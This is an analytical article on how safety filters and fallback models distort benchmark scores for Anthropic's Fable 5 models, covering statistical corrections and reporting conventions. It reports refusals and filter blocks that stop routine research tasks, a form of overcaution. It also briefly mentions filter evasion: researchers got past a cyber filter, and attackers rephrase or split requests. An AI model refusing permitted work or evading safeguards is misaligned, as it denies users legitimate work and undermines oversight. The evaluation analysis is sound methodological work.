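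On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points less than Mythos 5. A filter fired in 20.9% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those. Opus 4.8 scores 5.3 points below Mythos 5 overall, so giving it a random fifth of the attempts should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. The drop may have been larger because the filter fires more often on tasks where the newer model is furthest ahead, or because Opus 4.8 does worse when it takes over half-finished work. Some of the gap could also be chance. Anthropic made 445 attempts with Mythos 5, and if it made as many with Fable 5, chance alone could easily produce a difference of two or three points.

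The gap on GPQA Diamond is much less likely to be due to chance. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% in Anthropic's own test, while Fable 5 scored 55.56% in Vals AI's test when blocked answers counted as failures. Vals AI used a different setup, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Anyone who took the lower score as a measure of scientific knowledge would have underestimated it by nearly 39 points.

Vals AI's fallback score of 93.18% was close to the Mythos 5 result, but only because Opus 4.8 is almost as good at these questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a competing family of models, lists Opus 4.8 at 92% on GPQA Diamond and Fable 5 at 92.6%.

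The substitute is much further behind in cybersecurity. ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. With fallback on, an outsider would measure roughly what Opus 4.8 can do, which is about half of what Mythos 5 achieved. The fallback score is least reliable as a guide to the new model's underlying capability in the fields where that model most outperforms the substitute, and providers also have reason to filter those fields.

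### Evidence that people misread the scores

These results establish that blocks lower scores. Showing that people misread those scores would require examples of someone overlooking the filter and concluding from a low score that the model was weak, and clear examples are rare.

The closest evidence comes from Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compared the model before its suspension with the version that returned in July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. On the company's software engineering test, APEX-SWE, the score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss was in "observability" tasks, in which the model looks for faults using logs and measurements from running software. The pass rate on those tasks fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the rate on tasks connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. On a test of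 general office work, the new version solved 243 of 480 tasks and the old one solved 246.

Mercor attributed the lost points to the added safeguards, but it also wrote that the new version "seems to struggle with diagnosis, as opposed to construction", which describes a weakness in the model. The earlier version had diagnosed far more of these faults, and the safeguards were the known change. Security work also involves searching logs for what went wrong in a system, so a broad cyber filter may well have blocked some of the diagnosis. This is a mild case of misreading, since Mercor also named the right cause.

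A similar problem arises in Sun and colleagues' comparison of fields. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both did best in areas such as computational mathematics and worst in education, which the researchers thought probably reflected "intrinsic model capability" along with differences in training. But Opus 4.8 had done part of Fable 5's work, especially in science, so Fable 5's results partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance. GPT-5.5 showed a similar pattern without Anthropic's filters, so the researchers' explanation may well be right, although the Fable 5 results are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

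OpenAI used the same benchmark to advertise GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its new models. The announcement listed Sol at 53.6, 13.1 points ahead of "Claude Fable 5 (adaptive reasoning)". These appear to be average task scores, which include partial credit, rather than the share of tasks passed in full. Fable 5's 40.5% roughly matches the average score from its June results, when Opus 4.8 had taken over from it on about a third of the tasks. This is a fair comparison of what customers would get, but not of the two models' abilities, because Fable 5's score includes Opus 4.8's work. The filters probably explain little of the gap, though, because Fable 5's pass rate was only slightly higher on the tasks it completed alone.

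OpenAI's table could also mislead readers who know about the fallback into thinking that Fable 5 is worse than its own substitute. It lists Opus 4.8 at 45.2%, above Fable 5, although Sun and colleagues had found Fable 5 clearly ahead in June. A more likely reason for the difference is that the figures come from different runs or versions of the test. Snorkel AI, which helped to fund the benchmark, lists 122 reference tasks for version 1.1, whereas the June set had 152.

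Elsewhere, OpenAI avoided the mistake by leaving Fable 5 out of its results for GeneBench Pro, a set of long genetics analyses, and explaining that the model refuses most of the questions. A zero or a very low score would have made Sol look better. For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested its own models with reduced safeguards and compared them with Mythos 5.

Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, also disclosed its exclusions. It compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed, and Fable 5 led 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl noted that it had excluded another 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Scoring those refusals as zeros would have lowered Fable 5's average to about 90.3, probably behind Opus 4.8. Without Tessl's report of the 26 refusals, readers could not have seen that the scoring rule could determine which model came out ahead.

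Misreading blocked answers as missing capability would do the most harm in tests for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. An evaluator who counted Fable 5's blocks as failures on ExploitBench might report that the model couldn't write exploits, even though the same weights can write them better than any model Anthropic had tested before. There is no well-documented case of this mistake in a published study of Fable 5. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the safeguards off and warned that its results might not be comparable with leaderboard entries that others obtain under a vendor's normal conditions.

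The shortage of examples is only weak evidence that the error is rare. Anthropic labelled and publicised its blocks, and the best-known testing firms reported them, so Fable 5 was an unusually easy case to get right. If an evaluator mistook blocks for wrong answers, other people couldn't tell from the published score and would need to see the raw responses.

### Credit for another model's answers

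The opposite error, crediting a model with another model's answers, is easier to find. When an evaluator turns on fallback, the results usually appear under the name of the model the evaluator meant to test.

ProgramBench is again the extreme example, as BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* describes. If every task fell back to Opus 4.8, that model earned the whole score, and the ranking doesn't measure how well Fable 5 rebuilds programs. Any difference between this entry and one for Opus 4.8 would come from chance or the test setup. The score might even understate Fable 5's ability, since Mythos 5 did somewhat better than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's version of the test.

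Vals AI's launch summary put Fable 5 first on every coding benchmark for which it had a score. These included Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 80.52%, though Vals AI listed that benchmark among the tests that fallback mainly affected. The firm disclosed the fallback on the same page, so a careful reader could discount the claim, but the disclosure can easily get lost when somebody copies the ranking. The headline of the Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, for instance, puts Fable 5 third with 22.0%, a composite score that includes Opus 4.8's work.

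A short label can prevent this. When *Claude Debuts Another Opus* compared later models on Artificial Analysis' index, it listed Fable 5 "with fallback" at 60 points, one behind the new Opus 5 and one ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. With margins this small, readers need to know that the Fable 5 entry combines two models.

Artificial Analysis went further and used a blended score to draw an inference about Fable 5's size. Fable 5 set a record on AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge, mainly because it got more questions right. Among models with published weights, larger ones tend to be more accurate on this test, so Artificial Analysis suggested that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. But Opus 4.8 had answered 9% of the questions in Fable 5's place. If Opus 4.8 knew less about those topics, the blended score slightly understated Fable 5's knowledge, and the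 suggestion about size still stands. If the substitute had known more, the score would have overstated Fable 5's knowledge.

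## What can a score tell us when part of the test was blocked?

A blocked question leaves a gap in the data, like a survey question that somebody skipped. The evaluator doesn't know whether the model would have answered it correctly. Statisticians worked on this problem for decades before AI companies built filters, and evaluators can use their methods to work out what they can still conclude and what they would have to assume.

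Suppose a test has N items. The filter blocks B of them, the tested model passes C of the others, and a fallback model passes D of the blocked ones. Then:

- blocked-as-failure score = C/N
- answered-only score = C/(N − B)
- fallback score = (C + D)/N

In the invented biology test, N = 100, B = 20, C = 72 and D = 12, which gives the earlier scores of 72%, 90% and 84%. An evaluator who wants to measure underlying capability needs (C + M)/N instead, where M is the number of blocked items the model would have passed if nothing had stopped it. Nobody observes M, so using any of the three scores to measure capability means guessing it. The blocked-as-failure score is right only if M is zero. The fallback score is right only if the model would have passed exactly as many blocked items as its substitute did, which here is 12. The answered-only score is right only if the model would have passed the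 same share of the blocked items as of the rest, which here means 18 of the 20.

Scoring blocked questions as zero can badly understate what a model knows, as it did for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond. But it makes sense if the aim is to find out how often a system delivers a correct answer. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every refusal, unreadable answer and missing output as wrong. This scores all models on the same questions, so none can raise its score by declining the hard ones.

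### When an evaluator can leave the blocked items out

The error in the answered-only score depends on how many items the filter blocked and how different they were:

error = share of items blocked × (pass rate on the answered items − pass rate the model would have had on the blocked items)

If the model would have passed 12 of the 20 blocked biology questions (60%), the answered-only score of 90% is too high by 0.2 × (90 − 60) = 6 points. If it would have passed all 20, the score is 2 points too low.

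Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when a researcher can ignore the process that made the data go missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, which van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, traces to Rubin's paper:

- **Missing completely at random.** Every item has the same chance of going missing, as when a server occasionally drops a request.
- **Missing at random.** The chance depends only on things the evaluator can see, such as the topic. Among questions on the same topic, a block is no more likely for those the model would pass than for those it would fail.
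- **Missing not at random.** Even among questions that look alike to the evaluator, the chance of a block is related to the answer that nobody saw.

The name of the middle case, “missing at random”, is confusing, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that researchers had used it inconsistently. Suppose a filter blocked a random half of the virology questions and let everything else through. The blocked answers would be missing at random, because topic alone explains the difference in block rates. The answered-only score would still be biased, since virology would make up a smaller part of the answered questions than of the test. The score would be too high for a model that was weaker in virology than in other topics, and too low for one that was stronger.

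Real filters probably don't block questions at random within a topic. An input filter is more likely to block the virology questions that most resemble weapons work, and these may also be harder or more specialised than the others. An output filter checks the model's answer. If it is designed to catch working exploits, it may well block a good attempt and let a muddled one through, so a block could be a sign that the model was succeeding. Both kinds of selection make the data missing not at random, but they can push the answered-only score in opposite directions, so an evaluator may not know whether the score is too high or too low.

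### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed an approach that makes no assumption about the missing answers. It is called partial identification, because the data narrow a quantity down to a range but not to a single value. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from an identity, which for a blocked test reads:

overall pass rate = (pass rate on answered items × share answered) + (pass rate on blocked items × share blocked)

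The evaluator can observe everything on the right except the pass rate on blocked items, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Putting in the two extremes gives the worst-case bounds:

C/N ≤ score without blocks ≤ (C + B)/N

For the biology test, the bounds are 72% and 92%. The distance between them always equals the share of questions blocked. A test with ten times as many questions and the same block rate would have bounds just as far apart, because asking more questions reduces the effect of chance but doesn't show how the model would have answered the blocked ones.

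An evaluator can get a narrower range, or a single number, by assuming something about the missing answers. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Horowitz and Manski (1995) applied bounds of this kind to surveys in which some people don't respond.

The same bounds now appear in AI research. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a test of image recognition with 500 pictures, reports them for answers lost to technical failures. With one answer missing, a GPT model's score had bounds of 51.4% and 51.6%, a gap too small to matter.

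Comparisons between two models need wider bounds, because either model may have missing answers. The smallest possible lead for model A is its lower bound minus model B's upper bound, and the largest is A's upper bound minus B's lower bound. If that whole range is above zero, the missing answers can't have changed which model came out ahead, although chance still might have. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) used such bounds in 270 comparisons of how well language models predict individual people's answers when given different information about those people. The bounds excluded zero in 256 comparisons. That number fell to 102 when the researchers also allowed for chance in which people they had sampled.

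### Two tests of Fable 5.1

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has enough data to apply these formulas to real results. In September 2026 the firm ran Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. For several tests it published both the score with fallbacks and the score with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. SRE Bench had by far the largest share of assisted tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 had a small share.

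Vals AI reported the results as percentages. The pass counts in this table come from multiplying those percentages by the number of tasks, which gives almost exact whole numbers.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (N) | 262 | 267 |
| Assisted tasks (B) | 195 | 23 |
| Passed without assistance (C) | 28 | 211 |
| Passed with assistance (D) | 32 | 16 |
| Blocked-as-failure score | 10.7% | 79.0% |
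| Fallback score | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Answered-only score | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Worst-case bounds | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the choice of score makes a modest difference. Even without making any assumptions, we can say that Fable 5.1 would have passed between 79% and 88% of the tasks if nothing had been blocked.

We can learn very little from the SRE Bench result about what Fable 5.1 can do. The answered-only score, 28 out of 67, is almost four times the blocked-as-failure score, and the bounds are 74 points apart. A rival that scored 30% on this test could be much better than Fable 5.1 or much worse. Vals AI ranked Fable 5.1 tenth of 37 models using its fallback score, with a margin of ±2.60 points. That margin matches the standard error for a pass rate of 22.9% on 262 tasks, so it accounts for chance variation but not for the uncertainty from the 195 assisted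 tasks.

An assisted task may include work by both Fable 5.1 and an Opus model, because Fable 5.1 may have done most of the work before a filter stopped it. The 32 assisted passes therefore can't be credited to the Opus models alone, and counting them as failures may deny Fable 5.1 credit for work it did. The worst-case bounds allow for this because they cover every result Fable 5.1 could have had on those tasks by itself.

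Only 16% of the assisted SRE Bench tasks ended in a pass, compared with 42% of the others. The blocked tasks may have been harder, or the Opus models may have been weaker or had trouble taking over half-finished work. An evaluator could learn more by running Opus 5 alone on the whole test. If it also did much worse on the 195 assisted tasks than on the other 67, the assisted tasks are probably harder. Opus 5 has filters too, but Anthropic says they are less likely to trigger than Fable 5.1's, so the results should have fewer gaps.

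Mild assumptions can narrow the bounds, though not to a single number. Fable 5.1 is generally stronger than its substitutes, so it would probably have passed at least as many of the assisted tasks by itself. If so, the lower bound for SRE Bench rises to the fallback score of 22.9%. If we also assume that Fable 5.1 would have done no better on the assisted tasks than on the rest, the upper bound falls to the answered-only score of 41.8%. The second assumption is much less secure, because the low pass rate on assisted tasks could be due to the substitutes rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

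### How blocks build up in long tasks

A filter can disrupt most of a test even if it rarely blocks any single request, because an agent sends a new request at every step and the filter checks each one. If every step has the same independent chance p of being blocked, a run of n steps avoids every block with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per step, about 40% of 50-step runs hit at least one block (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). If every SRE Bench task took 50 steps, a rate of about 2.7% per step would be enough to affect three-quarters of them.

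Steps in the same task are not independent, because each request usually includes the earlier conversation and some tasks are about sensitive matters from start to finish. Suppose the average chance of a block is still 1% per step, but all the blocks occur in a tenth of the tasks, where the chance is 10% per step. Almost all of those tasks would be blocked within 50 steps and none of the others would, so about 90% of runs would finish without a block. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the average block rate alone how many runs a filter will interrupt.

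Longer tasks are more likely to be blocked, which can distort the answered-only score even when the blocks have nothing to do with the content. Suppose half the tasks in a test take 10 steps and half take 200, and that without blocks a model would pass 90% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones, for an overall score of 60%. If each step has a 1% chance of being blocked, about 90% of the short runs would finish without a block, but only about 13% of the long ones would. The answered-only score would be about 82%, 22 points too high.

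The same thing can happen between two attempts at one task. An agent that gets stuck tends to take more steps than one that finds the solution quickly, so the failed attempt has more chances to be blocked. Blocking then removes more failures than successes from the evaluator's results.

### Scoring by topic

If a filter blocks some topics more than others, an evaluator can score each topic separately and then give it the weight it had in the full test:

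topic-weighted score = sum over topics of (topic's share of all items × answered-only score on that topic)

Suppose the 100 biology questions consist of 40 on virology and 60 on other subjects. The filter blocks 20 of the virology questions and none of the others. The model gets 15 of the 20 remaining virology questions right (75%) and 57 of the other 60 (95%). The topic-weighted score is 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 95 = 87%, compared with an answered-only score of 90%.

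This works if the answers are missing at random within each topic, so that the blocked virology questions are like the ones that got through. But the filter presumably let those through because they looked less dangerous. Manski points out that the observed data can't refute the missing-at-random assumption, because the answers that would contradict it are missing. The method also fails if the filter blocks every question on a topic, since there is then no pass rate to use. Dividing the topics more finely makes the questions within each one more alike, but it also makes it more likely that some topics will have every question blocked.

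Separate bounds for each topic are safer and still informative. In the example, the evaluator knows that the model scored exactly 95% outside virology. Its virology score without blocks could be from 37.5% to 87.5%.

### Comparing models on the questions they all answered

When scores count only the questions each model answered, two models' scores may come from different questions, so one model can lead just because its filter removed harder ones. Comparing models only on questions they all answered solves this problem, as Tessl did when it compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 shared tasks.

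*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. In one task, the judges chose which of two passages from a medical collection was more relevant to a query. The provider flagged about a quarter of Claude Sonnet's responses as refusals, while most of the other judges had none. The researchers argued that the lost verdicts were not missing at random, so they compared the judges on the items that all of them had answered under both wordings. They also calculated a harsher score that counted every refusal as a disagreement.

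In any experiment with prompts, a new wording can change whether the judge answers at all. If an evaluator tries two prompts and keeps only the answered items for each, any difference in the scores may come from which items dropped out rather than from better or worse answers.

The shared items support a fair comparison only on those items. For Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, there could be at most 67 shared items out of 262 tasks, and probably fewer after removing tasks blocked for other models. If three models each lost an unrelated 20% of a test, only about half of it would remain. The remaining questions would also be those that no provider considered sensitive, so the comparison would be least useful to someone studying dangerous capabilities.

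### Item response models

Educational testers have a more elaborate method for comparing people who answered different questions. An item response model estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every test-taker. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. An evaluator can estimate the difficulties from many models' answers and then estimate one model's ability from whatever it answered. A model that lost mostly easy questions to a filter would not suffer for it.

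The correction assumes that a single ability covers the whole test. If a model is better at virology than its answers on cell biology would suggest, those answers can't show it. The evaluator also has to decide how to treat the blocked questions. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted an item response model to 12 commercial models' answers on 3,773 biology and chemistry questions, and coded empty replies as wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than the older Opus 4.5 in chemistry but worse in biology, where accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.4%. The newer model may really be worse at these biology questions, but blocked questions counted as wrong could also explain part of the drop.

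Education researchers have argued about the same choice in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. PISA scored all missing answers as wrong until 2012. Since 2015 it has ignored questions that a student didn't reach but still marked skipped ones wrong, according to *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*. Many specialists prefer models with "latent ignorability". These models include each student's hidden tendency to respond as well as their ability, and assume that once both are known, skipping a question is unrelated to whether the student would have got it right. A more general version, the Mislevy-Wu model, drops that assumption.

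*On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) tested these approaches on PISA's 2018 mathematics results. For most countries, scoring missing answers as wrong fitted the data better than latent ignorability did, and the Mislevy-Wu model was also preferable to latent ignorability. These results make sense for students, who often skip questions they can't do. They are a poor guide to filtered tests, because filters can remove questions that a model would have answered well.

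Robitzsch's other objection does apply here. He argued that fit should matter less than fairness, and that a scoring method is unfair if countries can easily manipulate it. Providers control their own filters, so an answered-only score, or any similar score, lets them influence their results. In the biology example, blocking the remaining 20 virology questions would raise the answered-only score from 90% to 95%, whether or not the provider intended it.

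In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tested how well their item response method works when answers are missing. One simulation removed answers completely at random to represent safety refusals, slow connections and rate limits. Another, meant to cover questions that trigger safety mechanisms, removed answers not at random, deleting only the wrong answers of every model on the affected questions. The method recovered the models' rankings well in both. But a provider's filter can remove correct answers too, and it affects only that provider's models, so the second simulation provides little evidence about how the method would handle such a filter.

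### Checking against an unfiltered version

An evaluator with access to the same model without its filters could directly measure how much the filters changed the score. Vellum, a company that sells tools for AI developers, reproduces Anthropic's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long command-line tasks. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same underlying model, scored 55.8%. Vellum attributes the gap to tasks where Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Someone with only the Fable 5.1 score could add 5.1 points to estimate what the model would have scored without the safeguards.

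That correction might not work for another test, since the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 varied by test. It can also go out of date when the provider changes the filter. A correction calculated in June would have missed the drop that Mercor measured after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in July.

Running the unfiltered version on the blocked items is more reliable, and a random sample of them may be enough. Suppose an evaluator randomly selected 50 of the 195 assisted SRE Bench tasks and the unfiltered model passed 25. The estimate for the whole test would be (28 + 97.5)/262, or about 48%, with a 95% margin of roughly 9 points either way. The worst-case bounds for the same test are 74 points apart. Both versions would need the same weights and settings, and the evaluator, not the provider, would need to choose the sample.

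## How should blocked items be recorded and reported?

Most outside evaluators can't rerun blocked items on an unfiltered version of the model, but they still have to publish a result. In 2025 and 2026 they handled blocks in at least five ways, and their reports often lack the detail readers need to convert one kind of score into another.

### Five conventions

Artificial Analysis publishes a single blended score that includes the fallback model's answers. A customer who leaves fallback on would get roughly this performance. But readers can't separate the two models' work, so they depend on what the firm discloses about the amount of fallback. It has reported that amount in two different units. In June, it reported fallback on about 8% of tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1. Because the units differ,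 these figures don't show that blocks had halved. If Opus wrote only the last fifth of each affected task, and all tasks were about the same length, 4% of the tokens would correspond to 20% of the tasks.

Vals AI publishes two scores, one that counts the fallback model's answers and one that treats every fallback-assisted task as a failure, so readers can pick the one that matches how they would use the model. But the gap between the scores shows only how many assisted tasks passed, not how many tasks the filter interrupted. On Legal Research Bench, Vals AI reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.29% by the first method and 54.33% by the second, so assisted passes made up about 1% of the test. The filter may have interrupted 1% of the tasks, or it may have interrupted 30% and the Opus models failed nearly all of them. The worst-case bounds would be very different in the two cases. Vals AI gave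 the number of assisted tasks for SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but not for this test.

The firm's main results table for Fable 5.1 also appears to mix the two conventions. It lists the SRE Bench score with fallback (22.90%) and a figure of 5.83%, which matches the score on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark with assisted tasks counted as failures.

Agents' Last Exam separated the tasks that Fable 5 did alone from the composite ones that Opus 4.8 took over, and compared models on each group. Of the five conventions, this probably comes closest to measuring the model itself without special access. Its weakness is that which tasks fall in the first group depends on the filter. If Anthropic loosened the filter, more of the sensitive tasks would move into that group, and the pass rate could change even though the model hadn't. The evaluators would then have to rescore every rival on the new group.

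In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the separate stages of a penetration test. If a model explicitly declined to write an exploit, or gave only generic safety advice, they sent the same input again and left the refusal out of the capability score. This is reasonable when refusals are rare and roughly random. They were rare here, with 6 in 648 runs of the two exploit-writing stages, but three of the six came from Claude 3.7 when it was generating exploits. If the runs were divided evenly, each model had 36 at that stage, so reruns could have affected about 8% of Claude's results there.

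Rerunning blocked attempts biases the measured success rate when the chance of a block depends on how well the attempt is going. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in half of its attempts, and an output filter stops 80% of the working ones and 20% of the failures. Out of 100 attempts, 10 working exploits and 40 failures get through. An evaluator who reruns every blocked attempt until one gets through would report a success rate of 20% instead of 50%. If the filter mostly interrupts long, failing runs, the reported rate would be too high, because successes are more likely to get through. Reruns can also become impractical. The safeguards flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 runs on ExploitBench, so an evaluator would need about 137 attempts, on average, for each one that got through.

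BioSecBench-Refusal uses different denominators for its refusal rates and its pass rate. Wintermute and colleagues calculated refusal rates over all runs, so filter blocks, model refusals and attempts can be added together. When the agents had to judge whether a task was acceptable, the pass rate covered only runs that returned a valid decision. The refusal rates show how often a researcher would be stopped, and the pass rate shows how well the model judges tasks when it returns a decision.

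Comparing the two can easily mislead readers. In one pairing, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and GPT-5.5 itself refused another 20%, so the model's refusal rate was 20% of all runs but about a third of the runs that got past the filter. The refusal rates are also flawed because they count runs without usable output, about a tenth of the total, as not blocked.

### What evaluation software does by default

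An evaluator who doesn't choose a convention gets the software's default. Inspect is a widely used evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to the institute's *Fallbacks*, Inspect handles a filter block like any other output and scores it, typically as zero, as if the model had tried and failed. The log still contains the stop reason "content_filter", so the evaluator can find the blocks later, but the score doesn't distinguish them from real failures.

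The number of retries depends on which of Inspect's built-in agents the evaluator uses. By default, the react() agent doesn't retry a blocked step, while deepagent() retries up to three times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of being blocked, react() would get past the step half the time and deepagent() about 94% of the time. Two evaluators could therefore run the same test on the same model with default settings and get different block rates.

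Inspect can also turn a block into an error. By default, an error on any item ends the whole evaluation, so if an evaluator switches on this option without changing that default, the first block will end the run. The option also applies to AI judges unless the evaluator exempts them.

With fallback on, Inspect logs which model answered each request but not why a request was blocked, because Anthropic's API doesn't report the category of a block if a fallback model then answers. For single questions, an evaluator can get both the category and the fallback model's answer by first running the test without fallback and saving the categories, then sending the blocked questions to the fallback model separately. This doesn't work as well for long agent tasks, because the fallback model would start from the beginning instead of taking over partway.

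The software version can also affect refusal counts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists fixes from October 15 that made Inspect report refusals by xAI's Grok and Meta's Muse models when evaluators reach them through LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many providers. Evaluators who used LiteLLM with an earlier version of Inspect may have undercounted these models' refusals.

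Other tools have different defaults:

- **lmms-eval**, which tests models on images and video, could discard an entire run because one response was missing, according to a proposed change to lmms-eval. The change would replace missing responses with empty text, so the run could finish, but a grader would then normally mark them wrong.
- **Pydantic AI**, a library for building agents, has an option that treats every content-filter stop as an error, even if the provider returned part of an answer. Pydantic's *Raise Content Filter Error* describes it as something developers have to opt into.
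- **Future AGI**, which sells evaluation tools, counts empty text as a refusal in its refusal detector, according to Future AGI's *Is Refusal*. It would presumably have counted an empty response as a refusal where Wintermute and colleagues counted a run without output as not blocked.
- **Phoenix**, an evaluation tool from the company Arize, has a detector that covers safety refusals, missing information and questions outside the system's remit, according to Arize's *Refusal*. An evaluator who needs to know why a model didn't answer would have to sort these cases again.

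A provider's error codes can cause a single test to treat blocked items in two different ways. On Microsoft's cloud service, a blocked prompt returns an error, while a blocked answer returns a normal response with a content-filter label. A script that drops items that caused errors and scores the rest would exclude the blocked prompts but count the blocked answers as failures.

Evaluators should read a sample of their transcripts, including some that scored zero. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute went through 6,390 transcripts from the institute's tests and, in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, listed refusals as a quality problem, along with faults in how agents used their tools. They encouraged other evaluators to make similar checks.

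### Should evaluators measure the model or the deployed system?

Evaluators also disagree about what the score should measure. Some want it to measure underlying capability, because filters can fail, change or be absent elsewhere. Amazon researchers soon got past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic's partners had the same weights with filters lifted, and anyone who stole the weights would get the model without them. A low score with the filters on would be falsely reassuring in any of these cases.

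Others want to test the deployed system, because that is what users and most attackers use. A buyer gains little from a rating of a product they can't buy. A strong ability behind a reliable filter may also do less harm than a weaker one that anybody can use. If regulators looked only at underlying capability, they would treat a company with excellent safeguards the same as one with none.

The argument about attackers depends on how well the filter withstands someone trying to get past it. An ordinary benchmark doesn't test this, because it typically uses one fixed wording for each question, while an attacker can rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking parts or open another account. A low benchmark score with the filters on is therefore decent evidence about what a casual user will get, but much weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could get. To find that out, evaluators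 have to attack the safeguards deliberately.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argued that AI companies should publish test results from both before and after they apply safety measures. Testing beforehand shows what could happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or obtained the weights, and testing afterwards shows whether the safeguards work. A company that runs only the first test may release a model that is safe because it isn't very capable, then discover that its safeguards are inadequate for the next model. If it runs only the second, nobody knows how much harm a safeguard failure could do.

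They illustrated this with four models that were already public in 2025. First they measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
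| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o was above both, which they called a serious safety concern. OpenAI's o1 had similar knowledge but usually refused, so it appeared safe to offer through an API as long as nobody stole the weights. The other two models were below both thresholds. Bowen and colleagues said the thresholds were arbitrary and the exercise was a demonstration, not a formal safety assessment.

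The first test was also a substitute for the one they wanted, because they had no access to the models without safety measures. They instead used questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. That worked in 2025, but Fable 5's launch filter was so broad that an outsider repeating the test would probably have had many of the knowledge questions blocked too. A low score would then have made Fable 5 look reassuring, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did.

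Companies that publish both results also have to define "before". Bowen and colleagues criticised Anthropic for reporting on "low-refusal" versions of older Claude models without clearly explaining the term. The same problem arises with Mythos 5, which has the relevant filters lifted but can still decline a request because of its safety training. Evaluators should therefore name the configuration they tested instead of calling the result "pre-mitigation".

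*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* recommends that evaluators report both the model's peak score and the performance that a developer can count on. It argues that a score with or without the classifiers is not enough by itself, because the public can't use the version without them, and Anthropic can change the other version's score at any time by retuning them.

The first objection is a good reason not to use the unfiltered score in a buying guide, but it is much weaker for safety testing, where the worry is that somebody will reach the restricted version. The second objection applies to all results from the deployed system. Evaluators can partly address it by dating the score and retesting after the filter changes, but they can't promise that the score will still hold next month, whichever target they choose.

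### Which score for which decision?

A company deciding whether to release a model should start with what the model can do without filters or refusals, since that determines how good the safeguards need to be. It then needs results from people attacking the safeguards. A fallback score is nearly useless for this decision because it includes another model's work.

A buyer needs the score for the configuration they will use, on tasks like their own. That is the fallback score if they will leave fallback on, and the blocked-as-failure score if they won't. The answered-only score would overstate the product's performance for anyone whose work often triggers the filter. Buyers also need to consider cost, because Anthropic bills each attempt at the rate of the model that ran it. A biology laboratory could pay Opus prices for most of its answers and also pay for Fable's blocked attempts. Inspect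 leaves some of these charges out of its cost estimates because it cannot determine whether Anthropic charged for a block without the block's category.

Regulators need results both with and without the safety filters. If a legal threshold depends on what a model can do, filters could make a dangerous model score below it. But a regulator checking a company's claim that its safeguards work has to test the system as the company deploys it. Bowen and colleagues recommend that government institutes get access to models without the safety measures, under strict security, so that the institutes don't have to take the company's capability results on trust.

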